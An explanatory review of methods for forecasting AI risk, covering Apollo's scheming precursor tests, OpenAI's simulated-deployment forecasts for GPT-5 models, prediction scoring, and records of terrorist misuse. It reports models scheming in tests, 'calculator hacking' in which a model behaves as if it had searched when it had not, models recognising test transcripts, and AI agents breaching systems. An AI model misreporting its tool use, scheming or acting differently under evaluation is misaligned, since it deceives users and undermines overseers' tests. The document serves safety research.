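The precursor scores had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability, compared with 0.41 for the scheming scores. General capability was therefore associated with about 67 per cent of the variation in the precursor scores (the correlation squared), but only 17 per cent in the scheming scores. The precursors mostly tracked how capable a model was, which mattered much less for the later tests. Apollo acknowledges that its scheming tests partly measure willingness. A model that could scheme but was not inclined to would score low on them, and the precursor would look like a false alarm even if it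 correctly indicated the ability.

Apollo calls its work a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small number of tests. It also ran both sets of tests on the same models afterwards, which shows whether the scores correlate but not whether a warning would have come in time. Scheming in a test is also not real-world harm, and *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) has the same limitation because its 400 validation cases, built from 20 scenarios, are all simulated.

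### When a precursor gives no warning

A precursor helps only if developers test a model that has the easier ability but not yet the dangerous one. Let *g* be the time between the arrival of the two abilities and *d* the time between one tested model and the next. If the release dates are random relative to the abilities, then for *g* no longer than *d*

chance of a warning = *g* / *d*

If the gap *g* is two months and a new model appears every six months, the chance is one in three. Testing more often raises the chance, unless both abilities arrive at once, which makes *g* zero.

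A dangerous ability can also appear before the ability that a test treats as its precursor. Test designers tend to assume that models learn things in the order people do, but models may not. Apollo's hard tasks required an insight that scheming did not, so a model could fail them and still be able to scheme. The break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 may be a similar case, because a developer who treated a completed attack on AISI's range as the precursor would have had no warning from the previous model.

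A warning also has to come early enough for the developer to act on it. If good filters take four months to build and the warning comes two months before they are needed, the developer will finish them too late.

Apollo recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. The developer then doesn't have to guess the order in which abilities will appear, but also gets no advance warning, so it would need to have safeguards ready before a test comes back positive.

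### OpenAI's forecasts from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with how it behaved after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. They used about 1.3 million conversations in all.

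For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised them on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. OpenAI described the exercise as a pilot in its safety report on GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers reconstructed the forecasts afterwards.

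They compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine kinds of forbidden content, so three releases provide 27 comparisons. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

| Cases | Simulation right | Standard tests right |
|---|---|---|
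| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold, GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Williams and colleagues report that the simulation was right in 92 per cent of cases and the standard tests in 54 per cent, or 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Part of the simulation's advantage comes from the three extremism cases, where the standard tests found no bad answers from any model and so predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. The two methods disagreed five times, and the simulation was right every time. Two equally good methods would produce such a one-sided result about 6 per cent of the time, so the simulation is probably better, but by an uncertain amount.

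A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average. Rates changed at least 1.5-fold in 11 categories, and the simulation came closer in 8 of those, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 had done this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the simulated and live set-ups. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been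 about 2.5-fold.

The method did better at finding a new fault. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. A standard test can catch such a fault only if someone has already thought of it. But this is a single success, identified in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the standard test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of the real conversations. For simulated conversations, the rate was at most about 14 per cent, within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. Unprompted remarks about being in a test of its behaviour appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, compared with 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of transcripts from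 tests for scheming and cheating.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. For coding agents, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Another model initially mistook these for real responses only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past records, that rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing. The simulation is therefore realistic, but it has not yet been shown to forecast what agents will do.

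People outside OpenAI could use a less accurate version of the method. Using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted 64 per cent of the time which of two models would behave better. Their estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

### From common faults to rare catastrophes

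A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The GPT-5.4 study could at best rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. A fault just below that level would occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. As an invented example, suppose that one conversation in 10,000 concerns dangerous pathogens, and testers check 100,000 of those and find 10 seriously harmful replies. The overall rate from this source is then

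(1 / 10,000) × (10 / 100,000) = 1 in 100 million

An ordinary sample of a million conversations would have had about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one such reply.

This works only if testers know which conversations are risky. The old conversations also come from users of an older model. A more capable model may attract people who didn't think the old one was worth asking, or requests for things the old one could not do. The simulation also covers one reply at a time, but an attacker can spread a project over weeks and several accounts so that no single reply looks harmful.

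OpenAI did not track what people did with the answers, so even a perfect forecast of harmful replies would not predict harm. Its researchers could check their forecasts of common faults against hundreds of thousands of real replies, but no such record exists for correcting a bad forecast of catastrophic misuse.

### Writing the prediction down

A developer can still state its predictions in advance so that others can check them. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan of GovAI proposed a version of this for regulators. The regulator would describe a new set of tests to a developer, prevent it from running them, and ask whether the model would succeed at each task. If the developer's predictions were no better than chance, or no better than those of experts who knew only basic facts such as the model's size, the developer probably would not understand what its own test results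 meant for new situations.

Chan considers penalising developers more for underestimating a model's abilities than for overestimating them, since underestimates can lead to a dangerous release. But he warns that developers would then exaggerate their models' abilities. He suggests that regulators also judge the reasoning behind each prediction, or look for developers who consistently overestimate.

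Chan's developers predict the results of other tests, but the same approach could be used to predict real-world events. Before a release, a developer would write down a precise outcome, its probability, a deadline, and who will decide whether it happened, and an outside body would keep the prediction. The developer and outside investigators would then watch for the outcome, using methods they had agreed on beforehand, and publish the prediction's score after the deadline. The prediction should also state which safeguards it assumes, because good safeguards can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Readers can tell that forecasters were badly wrong about the biology trial only because the forecasters had committed to numbers.

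The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between probability and result:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the probability given to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, and somebody who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. These are invented predictions for the year after the release of a model with strong cyber skills:

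| Event | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers confirm 100 flaws found by the model | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A downloadable model matches its score on AISI's range | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Police link an intrusion to the model | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| An attack using the model costs over $1 billion | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

The average is about 0.073, which looks good, but it depends very little on the forecast for the event that matters most, the billion-dollar attack. If the developer had given that attack a probability of 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the score would hardly have changed. Even if the attack had happened, the squared gap would have been 0.96 for the forecast of 2 per cent and 0.998 for the forecast of 0.1 per cent, although the first probability is 20 times the second.

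A score based on the logarithm of the probability separates the two forecasts better. With −ln *p*, the penalty after an attack would be 3.9 for the 2 per cent forecast and 6.9 for the 0.1 per cent forecast. Williams and colleagues used a score of this kind for their formal comparisons. A single event provides little evidence under any formula, though, so developers also need predictions about more common steps towards harm, such as confirmed flaws or completed laboratory tasks.

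### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine predictions, which it calls falsifiable, about how the first major terrorist attack with AI may occur, whether cyber, biological or chemical. Harvard's Belfer Center published it in October 2026. Nobody can settle these predictions until such an attack happens. The same attack could then settle all nine, so nine correct predictions would be weaker evidence of foresight than nine correct predictions about separate events.

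Stephen Casper explained the thinking in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The outcome is well defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A judge would still need a rule for how much help from AI makes an attack "AI-enabled", because attackers may have asked a chatbot for something they could have found in a library.

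Casper expects the attackers to use either a downloadable model or a closed one with poor safeguards. If investigators can identify the model, they could check whether it was downloadable. Whether its safeguards were poor is harder to judge, because the safeguards of any closed model used in an attack will look poor afterward. The prediction would then be almost impossible to disprove, unless somebody had rated each company's safeguards before the attack.

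Casper says there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and that something will eventually happen. Neither statement sets a date by which it could be proved wrong. He is more specific about downloadable models, which he thinks might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Testers could check this by running a downloadable model and those two on the same cyber range. He gave no probability, however, and the prediction is about what the models will be able to do, not whether anyone will use them in an attack.

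The State of AI Report contains a prediction that outsiders can check more easily. It predicted a security incident involving AI agents or deepfakes severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to call an urgent meeting. Its publishers define what would count as fulfilling the prediction, and such meetings leave public records. But a meeting would indicate how alarmed governments were more than how much damage was done, since they might meet over an incident that did little harm or ignore one that did a lot.

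### What the records of misuse leave out

Scoring a prediction about harm requires a record of what happened, including whether an attempt succeeded, and existing records are patchy. Developers' own reports are the most detailed because a company can read what people asked its model to do, but it sees much less of what they did next. Elgan (2026), in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic linked users in Yemen to work on long-range missiles, and he treats the weapons as under construction. ABC News, apparently writing about the same users, reported that they had failed.

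The number of reported cases also depends on how hard a company looks. If it detects 10 per cent of misuse one year and 20 per cent the next, its reports will double even if misuse has not changed. Uneven detection can also make a test look better than it is. For example, two models might each have 100 cases of misuse, but the developer watches the first more closely because a test flagged it, and finds 40 cases there and 10 with the other. The test would then seem to have identified a model with four times as much misuse, when both had the same amount. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Developers could avoid it by monitoring a random sample of use in the same way for every model, though that would not help with downloadable models.

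Outside researchers find different cases depending on where they look. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models and found only one extremist chatbot in use, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. But 27 former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria told Antonia Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer paper, in interviews that the group had used leading AI models since 2023 for tactics, weapons and security. Juelich notes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that none of this has reached the scale of the catastrophes that AI developers warn about.

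Juelich's interviews are good evidence that an armed group can use AI for years with little public trace. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helped, since former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and nobody can compare the group with one that didn't use AI. The Combating Terrorism Center has published a more sceptical argument that many predicted uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists usually prefer technology that is cheap, accessible and reliable. Ordinary chatbots are at least cheap and accessible, so this argument casts more doubt on predictions about exotic weapons than on the everyday uses Juelich describes.

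Governments can seize phones and question suspects, so they learn things that companies cannot. But they usually start investigating after an attack or an arrest, so they miss people who tried and gave up, and they may keep their findings secret. Incident databases rely heavily on press reports and official statements, so they miss much of what those sources miss. They also need a consistent unit for counting incidents. The Harvard Gazette reports that AI agents breached "hundreds of corporate and government systems" in 2026, but one intrusion can involve dozens of systems, as at Hugging Face.

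Attacks by AI agents acting without human direction may be especially hard to record. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that investigators usually trace attackers through their contacts and motives, and an agent has no human network to trace. It could also do in hours what takes a human group weeks. An investigator might therefore blame an unknown criminal, and the case would never be used to judge how well a test of the model predicted harm.

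Comparing independent lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing. If developers know of *n*₁ cases, police know of *n*₂, and *m* cases are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If developers listed 40 cases and police listed 30, with 6 on both lists, the estimated total would be about 200, of which only 64 are known. The formula assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. If developers refer cases to the police, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low, though it would still be useful as a minimum. To count the overlap, companies and police would have to share enough detail to recognise the same case.

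Even a complete list of past misuse would omit attacks that nobody has tried. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call judging future risks only by past experience the Lucretius problem. They propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios to find harms that nobody has yet considered. Before a release, developers could assign probabilities and dates to the most plausible scenarios and to the earlier signs that each implies, then score those signs as they appear or fail to appear.
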